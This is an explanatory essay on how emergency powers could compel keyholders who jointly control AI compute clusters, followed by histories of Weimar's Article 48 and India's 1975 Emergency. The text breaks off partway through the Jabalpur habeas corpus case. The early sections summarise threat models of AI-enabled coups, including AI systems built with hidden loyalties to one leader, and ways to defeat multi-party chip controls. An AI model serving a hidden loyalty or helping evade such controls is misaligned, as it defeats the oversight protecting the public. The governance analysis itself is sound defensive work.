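# Emergency Powers as a Way to Compel AI Compute Keyholders

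## What are compute keyholders, and how could an emergency order reach them?

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government gains, or starts to use, when it declares that a crisis threatens the country. They let the executive act faster and with fewer checks than usual. It may issue rules without a legislative vote, direct private companies, take over property or detain people. Most constitutions provide for these powers in some form, because wars and epidemics can require action before a legislature can pass a law. Governments have also used them to escape the control of parliaments and courts.

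AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run large AI models. Several researchers have proposed putting the largest clusters of these chips under joint control, so that nobody could use a cluster for certain purposes until several separate people or bodies, called keyholders, had approved. A declared emergency threatens this arrangement because it may give one office lawful power to tell all the keyholders what to do.

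### Why someone seizing power would want the compute

The most detailed account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper argues that even dictators have so far needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the ministries, and that these people's reluctance to do something plainly illegal has been an important check on power. AI systems that could replace them would remove that check.

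Forethought describes three ways this could happen. Institutions could deploy AI systems that openly obey one leader. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everybody. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to far stronger AI than anyone else has, and use it for weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Control of compute matters most for exclusive access, because whoever controls the chips decides which models run, how many copies, and for whom. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

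Heads of state and military leaders are a concern here, as well as company executives. Forethought thinks heads of state and military leaders "may well be able to demand access on ..." and that employees would struggle to stop them. Its scenarios repeatedly involve emergencies. In one, a head of state attacks his own country's infrastructure with AI, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. In another, a president hacks the military's AI systems and imposes martial law. These scenarios are fictional and assume AI that beats top human experts in the relevant fields, but a demand for access requires only official authority and a plausible crisis.

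Forethought proposes spreading authority over AI among more people, for instance through contracts that give both company and government a veto over dangerous projects, or through regulation that requires approval before certain deployments. It concedes that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove some of these rules. But it argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means, so even a removable barrier could prevent most attempts. This is a reasonable guess about motives, and the case for keyholders relies on it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht reaches a related view by different reasoning. He expects states to bring frontier AI under national security control whatever anyone says, and wants the security arrangements to distribute some power as well as concentrate it.

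### How joint control would work

The usual form is m-of-n control, in which at least m of the n keyholders must approve. *Governable AI* (2025) applies this to signing rules that an AI system must obey, and compares it to a parliamentary majority vote.

An approval here is a digital signature. The keyholder uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Designers can combine approvals by giving each keyholder a separate key and having the machine count valid signatures, or by splitting one key into shares so that any m keyholders can produce a single joint signature. For the same choice in robotics, *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses separate signatures as the simplest option. A joint signature is more compact, but the signers have to run an interactive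 procedure both to create the key and to sign. Separate signatures also show who approved, which a joint signature alone normally does not. That record could matter a good deal after a disputed emergency.

From request to running machine, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Someone who wants the cluster sends the keyholders a request that describes the job, its size and its duration.
2. Each keyholder examines the request and signs it or declines.
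3. Once m of them have signed, the signatures form a licence, which is a permission with a limit and an expiry date.
4. The chips check the licence against public keys that they already hold, and run until it is used up or expires.

The last step is the hard one to build. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs in order to work. Each block has a counter that reads zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authorising party, which returns a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the licence and raises the counter. Each authorised operation lowers the counter by one, and at zero the block stops working. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1 per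 cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie leaves open who should do the authorising, but recommends that several independent parties hold the signing keys together, so that a thief could not get all the keys from one party.

A broader design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say this processor could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders or enforce rules on it. One possible rule is that the chip runs only with a time-limited licence, which could require a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them.

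In both designs, the chip stops when its permission lapses. Petrie and colleagues explain that the owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block a message telling it to stop. Forging a missing licence would be harder. So if the keyholders do nothing, the cluster eventually stops running.

### What exists and what is only on paper

Very little of this exists as a working system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already routinely suspend a customer's account or restrict its chips. Off-switches inside the chip still require research and development. Joint cryptographic control of training runs had no prototype and got the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who should choose the keyholders, or what should happen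 when one does not answer.

Some parts of a keyholder system already exist. The H100 chip has keys fused into it by the manufacturer, and it checks that its firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip, has a valid signature. Companies also have their own approval rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in May 2025 that access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) required authorisation by two parties. But a company can change its own rules, and they protect the cluster only as long as the staff who operate it follow them. Building the lock into the hardware would take years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work until chips with built-in flexHEG hardware displace older ones in frontier development. Firmware changes would be ready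 sooner but would give weaker protection.

Proposals for joint control are easier to find than prototypes. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length argument against building superhuman AI, suggests in a note that chips could require signed messages from N of M "governors". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a fuller version, in which chips would start a large job only after all the required parties had signed it. Those parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also warns that although joint control makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless, it gives great power to everyone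 with a veto. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a job to judge it, which may mean showing them commercial or military secrets.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a dilemma in choosing how many approvals to require for rule changes under agreements between states. If every approver must sign each change, no group can gang up on one member, but any member can hold the rest hostage by refusing to sign and letting the current rules expire. The paper proposes letting a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the existing rules in a deadlock. Requiring only k of n votes for a change makes hostage-taking harder but makes it easier for a group to gang up on a member.

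Most of these designs make governments the approvers, and the designers worry mainly about one state exploiting another. A domestic emergency is a different problem because the state makes the law that binds the other keyholders.

### Seven keyholders and a message at night

Suppose it takes five of seven keyholders to unlock a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The keyholders are the company that owns the data centre, the AI developer that rents it, the national AI regulator, an independent auditor, a retired judge, a nominee of the opposition parties in the legislature, and a research institute in an allied country. At 11.40 one night, the head of government's office tells all seven in a message that the government has declared an emergency and that they must unlock the whole cluster by 4 a.m. for "national security". The message gives no other purpose and no end date.

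At 11.40 the auditor has no good way of knowing whether the government is telling the truth. A hostile state may be taking down the power grid, and the defenders may need the chips before morning. Or the head of government may have lost an election on Sunday and be lying about the emergency.

An unlock order is an order to release compute or permit a use of it. In this example, it needs signatures from five of the seven keyholders, so three refusals block it. In general, if m of n keyholders must sign, n − m + 1 refusals block an order. The regulator will probably sign because it is part of the government, so the government would need four more signatures from the other six keyholders. The institute abroad is beyond the reach of the country's law, but the six domestic keyholders can supply five signatures without it. Foreign keyholders could block an order by themselves only if there were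 at least three of them.

A stop order tells keyholders to halt or withhold a use of compute. The cluster's licence lapses unless five of the seven keyholders renew it, so three can shut the cluster down by declining. A government that wants to halt a dangerous training run therefore needs only three keyholders to comply, rather than the five it would need to take the cluster for its own use.

### Four legal forms

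A government that wanted to compel the seven keyholders would need a more specific legal basis than "national security", and the main candidates differ in where the power comes from.

| Legal form | Where the power comes from | What it could mean for the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional state of emergency | The constitution gives the executive extra powers after a declaration. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution is a famous example. | The executive might issue an emergency decree, a rule with the force of law, that overrides the statute or contract behind the keyholders. |
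| Enabling act | The legislature passes a statute that hands law-making power to the executive. | The executive could rewrite the keyholder rules itself, for as long as the act lasts. |
| Standing emergency statute | An ordinary law gives the executive particular powers in advance, with or without a declaration. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 is one. | The order has to fit the wording of the statute, and the keyholders' lawyers can check whether it does. |
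| Martial law | The armed forces take over some or all of the work of civil government, sometimes including the courts. | An officer might deliver the order, and a keyholder who refused might face a military tribunal. |

These can overlap. A government may declare a constitutional emergency and then ask the legislature for an enabling act, or use a standing statute while soldiers patrol the streets. The distinction still matters to a keyholder with four hours to decide, because the legal basis determines whether a court can review the order, when the power expires and the consequences of refusing. The seven keyholders in the example could reasonably start by asking which law the government is using.

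### Command, replace, seize

Whatever its legal basis, an order can do three things to a system of keyholders. The simplest is to command them to approve. The technology offers no defence against this, because a signature given under threat of prison is mathematically identical to one given freely. Separate keyholders are useful only if they can decide separately, and an order addressed to all of them at once undermines that independence. Aarne and Petrie see a similar weakness between states, where a country could split its votes among several independent representatives but would have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. Delay is a partial defence, and its value depends on whether the rules treat an unanswered request as a refusal.

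The government could instead replace the keyholders, dismissing the judge and the auditor and appointing people who will sign. Whether that works depends on where the keys are. Under a company policy, somebody only has to edit a list of authorised names. In Petrie's design the factory builds the public keys into the circuit, so a new appointee with a new key could approve nothing, and the government would have to make the old keyholder surrender the old key. FlexHEG devices, however, are meant to be updatable. Petrie and Aarne want them to accept an update only when enough of the pre-specified stakeholders authorise it, but they add that an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. If the five-of-seven rule also covered updates, a government would need five signatures only once, and could then name its own seven keyholders. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026)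 models a system in which the people an AI agent affects decide how much compute it gets. It makes the general point that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority, regardless of the organisation chart.

The government could also seize the hardware. With present-day machines this may be enough, because a ministry that holds the building and keeps the technicians at work can run the cluster without asking any keyholder. Chips with a working off-switch would change that. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to outlast a network outage, so a government that seized such a cluster could run it only until the current licence expired and would then need signatures again. It is uncertain how well the lock would hold against a state that possesses the chips, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. The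 lock would not protect a cluster from a stop order, since soldiers who control the building can cut the power.

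## How did Article 48 help turn German democracy into dictatorship?

Germany became a republic at the end of the First World War and adopted a democratic constitution in August 1919. Historians call this state the Weimar Republic, after the town where an elected assembly wrote the constitution. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, and, separately, a president, who served seven years and appointed a chancellor to run the government. Article 48 gave the president emergency powers. In the early 1920s the president used them against armed revolts and economic collapse, and after 1930 his successor used them to pass budgets. In 1932 and 1933 two chancellors used them, with the president's signature, to take over police forces and arrest opponents.

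### What the article allowed

The first of Article 48's five paragraphs let the president use the army against any German state that failed in its duties under federal law. The second mattered more. It applied when public safety and peace were "seriously disturbed or threatened", in the translation in Constitute Project's *Germany Prussia 1919* (1919). The president could then take "the necessary measures" to restore them, call in the armed forces and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, but the paragraph did not mention making laws. The seven rights, whose text is in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution* (1919), protected personal liberty, the home, private letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property.

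The main check was in Article 48's third paragraph, which required the president to inform the Reichstag of every measure at once and to revoke it if the Reichstag demanded. The fourth gave state governments similar powers in urgent cases. The fifth promised a statute to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. The legal scholar Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, in *El concepto de democracia de la Constitución de Weimar*, thinks such a statute could have stopped presidents from using decrees as a general substitute for legislation. Without it, the president decided for himself what an emergency required. She cites rulings in which Germany's highest criminal court treated the need for a measure as a matter of presidential discretion that judges could not review.

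### Why the Reichstag's veto was weak

Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within 30 days of the election. A president who disliked a vote to repeal his decree could therefore dissolve the Reichstag, issue the decree again and govern for up to 90 days before a new Reichstag could object. The constitution permitted only one dissolution "upon the same ground", but this limit was weak because a new decree gave the president a new ground. Lübbe-Wolff adds that lawyers read Article 25 as letting him dissolve the Reichstag even before it had demanded a repeal.

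Article 53 removed a second obstacle. Every decree needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister as well as the president's, so in principle a chancellor could refuse. But under Article 53 the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor without a Reichstag vote. The Reichstag could remove a chancellor by a vote of no confidence but could not choose the next one. Together these articles allowed what historians call a presidential cabinet, a government that relied on the president's support and his decrees because it had no majority in parliament.

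Hugo Preuß, who drafted the constitution, originally wanted emergency measures to require the Reichstag's approval, but the final text let them stand unless the Reichstag objected. A parliament too divided to agree on anything therefore left the decrees in force, when under Preuß's version it would have blocked them. Keyholder rules that treat an unanswered request as a refusal follow Preuß's version.

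### From putsches to budgets

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, used Article 48 often, against economic dangers as well as violent unrest. Lübbe-Wolff counts 113 uses of the emergency powers between 1919 and 1925, while Time's *GERMANY*, a magazine report from July 1930, counts 138. Time says that each use answered a clear emergency such as a riot, an insurrection or a putsch, but according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, Ebert used the article 63 times in 1923 and 1924 alone to deal with critical economic dangers. The museum also says that he gave up the extra powers after a short time on each occasion.

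Ebert's use of emergency powers set lasting precedents. In March 1924 he dissolved the Reichstag while it was debating whether to demand the repeal of crisis decrees that he and his chancellor thought necessary. Some of these decrees rested on enabling acts that the Reichstag had passed in late 1923. The historian Matthew Stibbe explains that the centrist parties preferred a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms to giving the army full powers. Lübbe-Wolff says that hardly anyone at the time seems to have considered what a less loyal president might do with the same powers.

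Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal who distrusted democracy, succeeded Ebert in 1925. By Time's count, he used Article 48 only seven times in his first five years, always with the Reichstag's consent. In March 1930 the governing coalition broke up, and Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning, a Centre Party politician without a majority, as chancellor. *July 1930*, a chronicle by the association Weimarer Republik e.V., lists the votes that followed. On 16 July the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against Brüning's bill to cover the budget deficit, partly through higher taxes. The government then enacted a modified version by decree. On 18 July the deputies voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day.

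He reissued the measures in modified form on 26 July. Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, an index to the Reichstag's records, lists three separate motions in the next parliament to repeal this decree, from Communist, Nazi and Nationalist deputies. *Time* magazine asked that year whether obstruction of a budget could endanger public security in a country at peace. If it could not, the constitution gave only the Reichstag a ready way to act.

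The September 1930 election made the Reichstag even less able to act. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.2 per cent. With so many seats at both extremes, a working majority was practically impossible, as Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1930* explains, and the Social Democrats decided to tolerate Brüning. When he issued new finance decrees that December, they voted against repeal because, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930*, a vote for repeal could have led to another dissolution. The motion failed by 293 votes to 253, according to a press report in Papers Past's *German Finance*, so Hindenburg did not have to dissolve the Reichstag this time.

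By 1931, decrees outnumbered statutes. A tally often printed in German textbooks lists 98 statutes and 5 Article 48 decrees for 1930, 34 statutes and 44 decrees for 1931, and 5 statutes and 66 decrees for 1932. The Holocaust Memorial Museum, which counts the times Hindenburg "invoked" the article, lists 60 for 1932. Ebert's totals are not directly comparable, because many of his uses dealt with unrest and made no general law. These counts also do not measure how much a single decree could do. Lübbe-Wolff notes that in the last years decrees replaced even the annual budget law.

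### New commanders for the Prussian police

Prussia, the largest German state, had more than half of the country's land and people. Social Democrats led its government and controlled its police. By the summer of 1932 this government was only a caretaker, because the state parliament could not agree on a successor. Franz von Papen, who had replaced Brüning as chancellor, decided to remove the Prussian government.

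*The Death of the Prussian Republic* (Beck, 1959) cites cabinet minutes that show ministers settling on action against Prussia and looking for a justification. The justice minister suggested Prussia's budget deficit. An informer in the Prussian interior ministry then supplied an exaggerated account of talks between a senior official there and two Communist deputies. The government could also point to real street violence, though Papen's cabinet had made it worse by lifting a ban on Nazi uniforms in June. Political fighting since then had killed 99 people and wounded 1,125.

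Hindenburg granted the powers on 16 July. Two days later Papen invited Prussian ministers to a meeting on 20 July, which his office said would concern finance and agriculture. When they arrived at ten in the morning, he told them that he was now in charge of Prussia. The decree, translated by Axel Tschentscher as *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932), was short and had no end date. It made the chancellor commissioner for Prussia, let him dismiss its ministers and gave all their powers to him and his appointees.

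Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, said that he would yield only to force. A second decree had put Berlin and the surrounding province under a state of siege, with General Gerd von Rundstedt in command. At eleven o'clock Rundstedt telephoned Albert Grzesinski, the chief of the Berlin police, and asked him to hand over his powers. Grzesinski asked Severing what to do and, by Grzesinski's account, which Beck follows, Severing advised him to give way. Grzesinski held out for an hour and a half, until a handful of soldiers arrested him and two subordinates. Papen's side had already named Kurt Melcher, a former police chief from Essen, to replace him. That evening, at an hour Severing had agreed to in advance, Melcher and two police officers went to Severing's office to meet his condition that he would yield only to force.

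Papen replaced the people at the top of the police and kept the usual chain of command, so he did not need to win over thousands of constables. By 22 July his commissioners had also removed the police chiefs of eight other cities, including Cologne and Kiel. According to *Prussian Cabinet*, a news report in Papers Past, the decree gave the federal government "the bulk of the legal armed forces". A Berlin police officer who refused the new commander that afternoon would have been rejecting an order signed by the president and the chancellor, at a time when his own minister was stepping aside.

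It is still hard to say whether the Prussian ministers should have resisted. Beck thinks that fighting the army would probably have led to a bloody defeat, and a general strike was unlikely to succeed during a depression. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1932* likewise points to the army's readiness to crush a revolt and to the divisions among workers. The ministers also trusted the courts to rule that Papen had broken the law. They had condemned him for putting reasons of state above it.

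The Reichstag could not help them on 20 July because Hindenburg had dissolved it in June. A standing committee demanded that Papen withdraw his decrees, but it had no power to compel him. When the new Reichstag met for business on 12 September, 512 of 560 votes went against Papen, according to Weimarer Republik e.V. Papen had already laid a dissolution order on the desk of its president, Hermann Göring, who ignored it until the vote was over. The order, printed in a newspaper held by the Badische Landesbibliothek (1932), gave as its reason the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of an emergency decree of 4 September. Constitutional experts quoted in a report in Papers Past thought that Papen had acted in time, and he stayed in office.

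### What the court decided

Prussia asked the Staatsgerichtshof, the court for disputes between the federal government and the states, for a temporary injunction. The judges refused, because an injunction would have decided in advance whether an emergency existed. Their reasoning was defensible, but the refusal left Papen's commissioners in control while the case went on. The commissioners kept replacing officials throughout the summer, and Beck concludes that by the time of the hearing nobody could realistically have restored the old administration.

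Gerhard Anschütz, a leading constitutional lawyer, argued that the president could use Article 48 only for its stated purpose, in proportion to the danger, by the mildest effective means, and temporarily. Carl Schmitt, who defended the federal government, argued for far wider discretion. On 25 October, 97 days after the takeover, the court ruled partly for each side. It found no evidence that Prussia had failed in its duties, so the first paragraph of Article 48 did not apply. But because the disorder was real, the second paragraph allowed the president to put Prussia's administration in federal hands for a time. The court held that the federal government's share of the blame for the disorder did not remove this power. The Prussian ministers kept their title and the right to represent the state in bodies such as the Reichsrat, the federal chamber of the states, but they did not regain control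 of the police.

Scholars disagree about the ruling. Herlinde Pauer-Studer, a philosopher writing in the journal Justice (2021), says that the court never addressed whether Hindenburg's use of Article 48 was constitutional. Beck's detailed account contradicts this, since the judges asserted a right to review the president's actions and rejected one of his two legal grounds. Beck calls the decision courageous. Lübbe-Wolff thinks the court helped bring about its own downfall by approving a fatal attack on a state's self-government. Her view fits the practical result better, since Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *October 1932* records that the commissioners carried on as before.

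### The Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Prussia's police were already under federal control, and Göring took charge of them the same day. On 27 February someone set fire to the Reichstag, and the next day Hindenburg signed an Article 48 decree, usually called the Reichstag Fire Decree, as a defence against "Communist acts of violence". German History in Documents and Images provides the full text in *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* (1933).

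Section 1 suspended all seven rights "until further notice", which in practice meant until 1945. Section 2 extended the method used in Prussia to the whole country. If a state failed to take the measures needed to restore order, the federal government could temporarily take over the powers of that state's highest authority. Papen had needed a presidential decree to remove Prussia's government in 1932, but Hitler's cabinet could now decide for itself that a state had failed and act without another decree from Hindenburg. Section 3 obliged state and local authorities to obey orders issued under section 2. Under section 4, anyone who called for disobedience faced at least a month in prison or a fine.

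This left a state's police minister in a worse position than Severing's. If he resisted, the federal government could replace him, and colleagues who urged him to hold out were committing a crime. In the days after the election of 5 March, the federal interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, used section 2 to put commissioners in charge of the police in states the Nazis did not yet govern, including Hamburg and Bavaria. Lübbe-Wolff argues that the court's ruling on Prussia gave the Nazis legal cover for bringing the remaining states into line.

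The police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats under the decree. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote and needed a coalition partner for a majority. Hitler wanted more than a majority, and the Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 let his cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Holocaust Memorial Museum says that Hitler relied on the precedent of Article 48 to pass the act, but its legal basis was Article 76, the procedure for amending the constitution, as Pauer-Studer points out in Justice. That procedure required two-thirds of the members to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree.

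Article 48 still helped to produce that vote. The Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and only the Social Democrats voted against the act. Theodor Heuss, a liberal who later became West Germany's first president, voted for it despite his doubts. The act was set to expire on 1 April 1937. Such a time limit works only if someone is free to refuse an extension, and by then the Reichstag was a one-party assembly, which renewed the act.

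### Was Article 48 a cause or a symptom?

Perhaps the emergency powers mattered less than this sequence suggests. A Reichstag with a stable majority could have passed its own budgets and dismissed any chancellor it disliked, but after March 1930 it had none. Helga Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930*, describes the government that fell that month as the last one formed by normal parliamentary means. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, enough to bring down any government, but they would never have formed one together. Lübbe-Wolff herself believes the main causes of the collapse lay outside the constitution. She says the state had the legal means to ban the Nazi organisations and lacked only the political will.

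This explains much of how Hitler became chancellor. It is less convincing about the missing majority, because Article 48 helped cause it. Lübbe-Wolff argues that the decree power relieved the parties of the pressure to compromise, especially those that expected the president to give them what they wanted anyway. The events of July 1930 support her argument. The Reichstag could have sat until 1932, and it had annulled Brüning's decree by only fifteen votes. Hindenburg dissolved it to save the decree, and in the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The depression might have produced a similar result even if the election had waited until 1932.

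Some of the disagreement comes from treating all the decrees alike. Brüning's finance decrees took the place of legislation. They were often harsh, but they left the opposition parties and the state governments in place, and a later Reichstag could have repealed them. The Prussian decree and the Fire Decree removed rivals from office or from politics, which took away the means of reversing the decrees.

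Pauer-Studer says that Article 48 served to save democracy before 1933 and to destroy it afterwards. Papen's takeover of Prussia does not fit this division, since he used the article against elected opponents six months before Hitler came to power. An editors' note to *A Final Appeal*, Papen's radio address of November 1932, describes his programme as a clear rejection of parliamentary democracy. The decrees are better sorted by what they did than by when the president signed them, though officials at the time could easily miss the difference between a decree that protected democracy and one that undermined it. By July 1932 they had followed orders under Article 48 for two years, and the order that dismissed Prussia's ministers had the same legal basis and the same president's signature as the orders that had raised their taxes.

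## What did India's 1975 Emergency permit, and what was changed afterwards?

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi obtained a declaration of emergency on the night of 25 June 1975. Her Congress party had governed India since independence in 1947 and had won about two-thirds of the seats in the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house of Parliament. Weimar Germany, by contrast, slid into rule by decree partly because nobody could assemble a majority in the Reichstag. During the 21 months of the Emergency, Gandhi's government jailed opponents without trial, censored the press, and persuaded the Supreme Court that detainees had no right to a hearing.

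Article 352 of the constitution let the president proclaim an emergency if he was "satisfied" that a grave emergency threatened India's security, "whether by war or external aggression or internal disturbance", as quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur Vs. S. S. Shukla Etc. Etc* (1976). The article did not define an internal disturbance, so a government could apply the phrase to strikes and protest marches. Once a proclamation was in force, Article 358 automatically freed the government from the limits in Article 19, which protects free speech, assembly and association. Article 359 also let the president suspend people's right to ask a court to enforce other fundamental rights.

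### The night of 25 June

There was a national railway strike in India in 1974 and a growing protest movement led by Jayaprakash Narayan, a veteran of the independence struggle. On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court convicted Gandhi of electoral malpractice and struck down her election to Parliament. On appeal, the Supreme Court let her attend Parliament but not vote (The Indian Express, 2024). Calls for her resignation grew, and Narayan asked the police not to follow immoral orders. Open Magazine's *14 Days to the Darkest Phase of Indian Democracy* suggests that she might have imposed an emergency even without the ruling, because she had often said in the preceding weeks that the nation needed shock treatment.

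Late on 25 June President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed showed his secretary, K. Balachandran, a one-page letter from Gandhi marked "Top Secret". The historian Gyan Prakash, quoted in Telangana Today, says it asked for a proclamation on the ground of internal disturbance. Gandhi wrote that she would have preferred to consult the cabinet first, but there was no time. Balachandran objected that under Article 74 the president acted on the advice of the Council of Ministers, which had not given any. Ahmed signed anyway at around 11.30 p.m., according to Jit (1978), a columnist who summarised the evidence given to the Shah Commission, the next government's official inquiry.

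Gandhi justified bypassing the cabinet by citing Rule 12 of the government's internal business rules, which let the prime minister permit departures from those rules. Jit points out that the same rules required a proclamation of emergency to go to the cabinet, and that ministers could meet at an hour's notice. The ministers met at 6 a.m. and approved the proclamation the president had already signed. According to Kashmir Observer, the whole cabinet endorsed her actions, with one or two minor exceptions.

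By then the police had begun arresting opposition leaders. Republic World (2023) reports that the lieutenant governor of Delhi later said the detentions that night followed a decision Gandhi had made at her home early in the evening. When members of the Lok Sabha (1977) asked about the orders, the Home Ministry replied that some arrests had come before any formal instructions and that it had no record of orders given orally or by telephone.

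Gandhi told the country on the radio that she faced a "deep and widespread conspiracy" (quoted in The Week, *Social unrest SC order dictatorial tendencies led to Emergency in 1975*, 2025). Narayan's appeal to the police gave her claim some support. But the home secretary and the director of the Intelligence Bureau, who were responsible for detecting a conspiracy, were among those who learned of the proclamation only on 26 June, according to Goyal's *When the Cabinet approved Emergency*. On 11 July, sixteen days after the president had declared the emergency, the bureau delivered a 34-page report on the need for one.

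The Shah Commission concluded that the decision was Gandhi's alone and unjustified, according to The South First's *Fifty years of Emergency*. Her political opponents had appointed the commission, and her supporters in Parliament called it an act of political prejudice. The commission's account of that night is still hard to dismiss because it rests on official records and testimony from senior officials who had served under her.

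### Detention, censorship and the courts

The government could already arrest people without the new proclamation. The Maintenance of Internal Security Act of 1971 (MISA) allowed preventive detention, or holding someone without trial to stop what they might do. A district magistrate or police commissioner could order it. The state government then had to approve the order within 12 days, the detainee was entitled to know the grounds, and an advisory board reviewed the case.

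Amendments in the summer of 1975 added section 16A, which removed detainees' right to know the grounds for their detention and to have an advisory board review it, whenever officials declared the detention necessary to deal with the emergency. Instead, the government reviewed its own decision every four months. From October, the law treated the grounds as state secrets. An act of January 1976 validated earlier detention orders as if some of these changes had been in force all along.

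Charan Singh, home minister in the government that succeeded Gandhi's, gave the totals in the Lok Sabha's *Written Answers* (1977). Officials had detained 34,630 people under MISA between 25 June 1975 and 19 March 1977, and had made section 16A declarations against 28,386 of them, or 82 per cent. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau gives the Shah Commission's figure as nearly 35,000. Republic World reports the commission's total as about 111,000 arrests and detentions, which also covers people held under a separate set of defence rules.

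Censorship began on 26 June, after a power cut had kept most Delhi newspapers from printing. Editors and publishers had to submit reports about certain government actions to an official before publishing them. The censorship order relied on the Defence of India Rules of 1971, which dated from an emergency declared during India's war with Pakistan that December. The war lasted two weeks, but the proclamation was still in force in 1975. Krishan Kant, a member of the upper house, cited the arrests in the Rajya Sabha's *Resolution seeking approval of Proclamation of Emergency* (1975). He argued that if the police could already detain people under MISA, the government had all the powers it needed against a conspiracy.

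On 27 June the president suspended everyone's right to go to court to enforce Articles 14, 21 and 22. These guarantee equality before the law, protect life and personal liberty, and set safeguards for people under arrest. He had issued similar orders before, but they applied only to people detained under particular laws. This one had no such condition, which later decided the most important case of the Emergency.

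### Three amendments

The two houses of Parliament approved the proclamation on 22 and 23 July, while many opposition members were in jail and censors controlled reports of the debates. Shyamnandan Mishra, who had himself been detained, called it "a captive Parliament" in the Lok Sabha's *Motion re* (1978), a debate on the Shah Commission's reports.

The law minister introduced the 38th Amendment on 22 July, and members of the Lok Sabha had to finish with it by three o'clock the next afternoon (Lok Sabha 1975). The amendment made the president's satisfaction "final and conclusive" and barred every court from examining whether a proclamation was valid. It also allowed overlapping proclamations, which removed any doubt about declaring a second emergency during the first. *Habeas Corpus Case and Its Culmination* (Mehrotra 2018) explains that earlier case law had let people sue after an emergency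 over breaches of the rights whose enforcement the president had suspended, and that the amendment barred those claims too.

The 39th Amendment followed in August. It took disputes over a prime minister's election away from the ordinary courts, declared Gandhi's election valid, and put MISA on a constitutional list of statutes shielded from challenges based on fundamental rights. In November, the Supreme Court struck down the declaration but upheld her election under an election law that Parliament had changed retrospectively.

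The far longer 42nd Amendment of 1976 extended the Lok Sabha's term from five years to six and cut back the courts' powers. One clause stopped any court from demanding to see the government's business rules, and Jit thinks it was meant to hide the misuse of Rule 12. Some of Gandhi's aides wanted a presidential system with a weaker Parliament and judiciary, according to the historian Srinath Raghavan in Saudi Gazette, but they never got it.

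On the morning of 26 June, an official had good legal reasons to doubt the proclamation, but by August Parliament had made it impossible to argue them in court.

### ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla

Detainees across India petitioned the High Courts for habeas corpus, an order that makes the government show a court its legal authority for holding someone. The government argued that the order of 27 June barred these petitions at the outset. Most of the High Courts disagreed, and the government appealed. The lead case is named after the additional district magistrate (ADM) of Jabalpur, a city in central India, and a detainee, Shivkant Shukla.

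The detainees had a precedent. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that even during an emergency, a prisoner could argue that his detention broke the detention law itself or that an official had ordered it in bad faith. These arguments relied on limits in the statute, and the president had not suspended those limits. In 1976 the government replied that the 1963 ruling concerned a narrower presidential order, which shielded only detentions under the Defence of India law from challenge.

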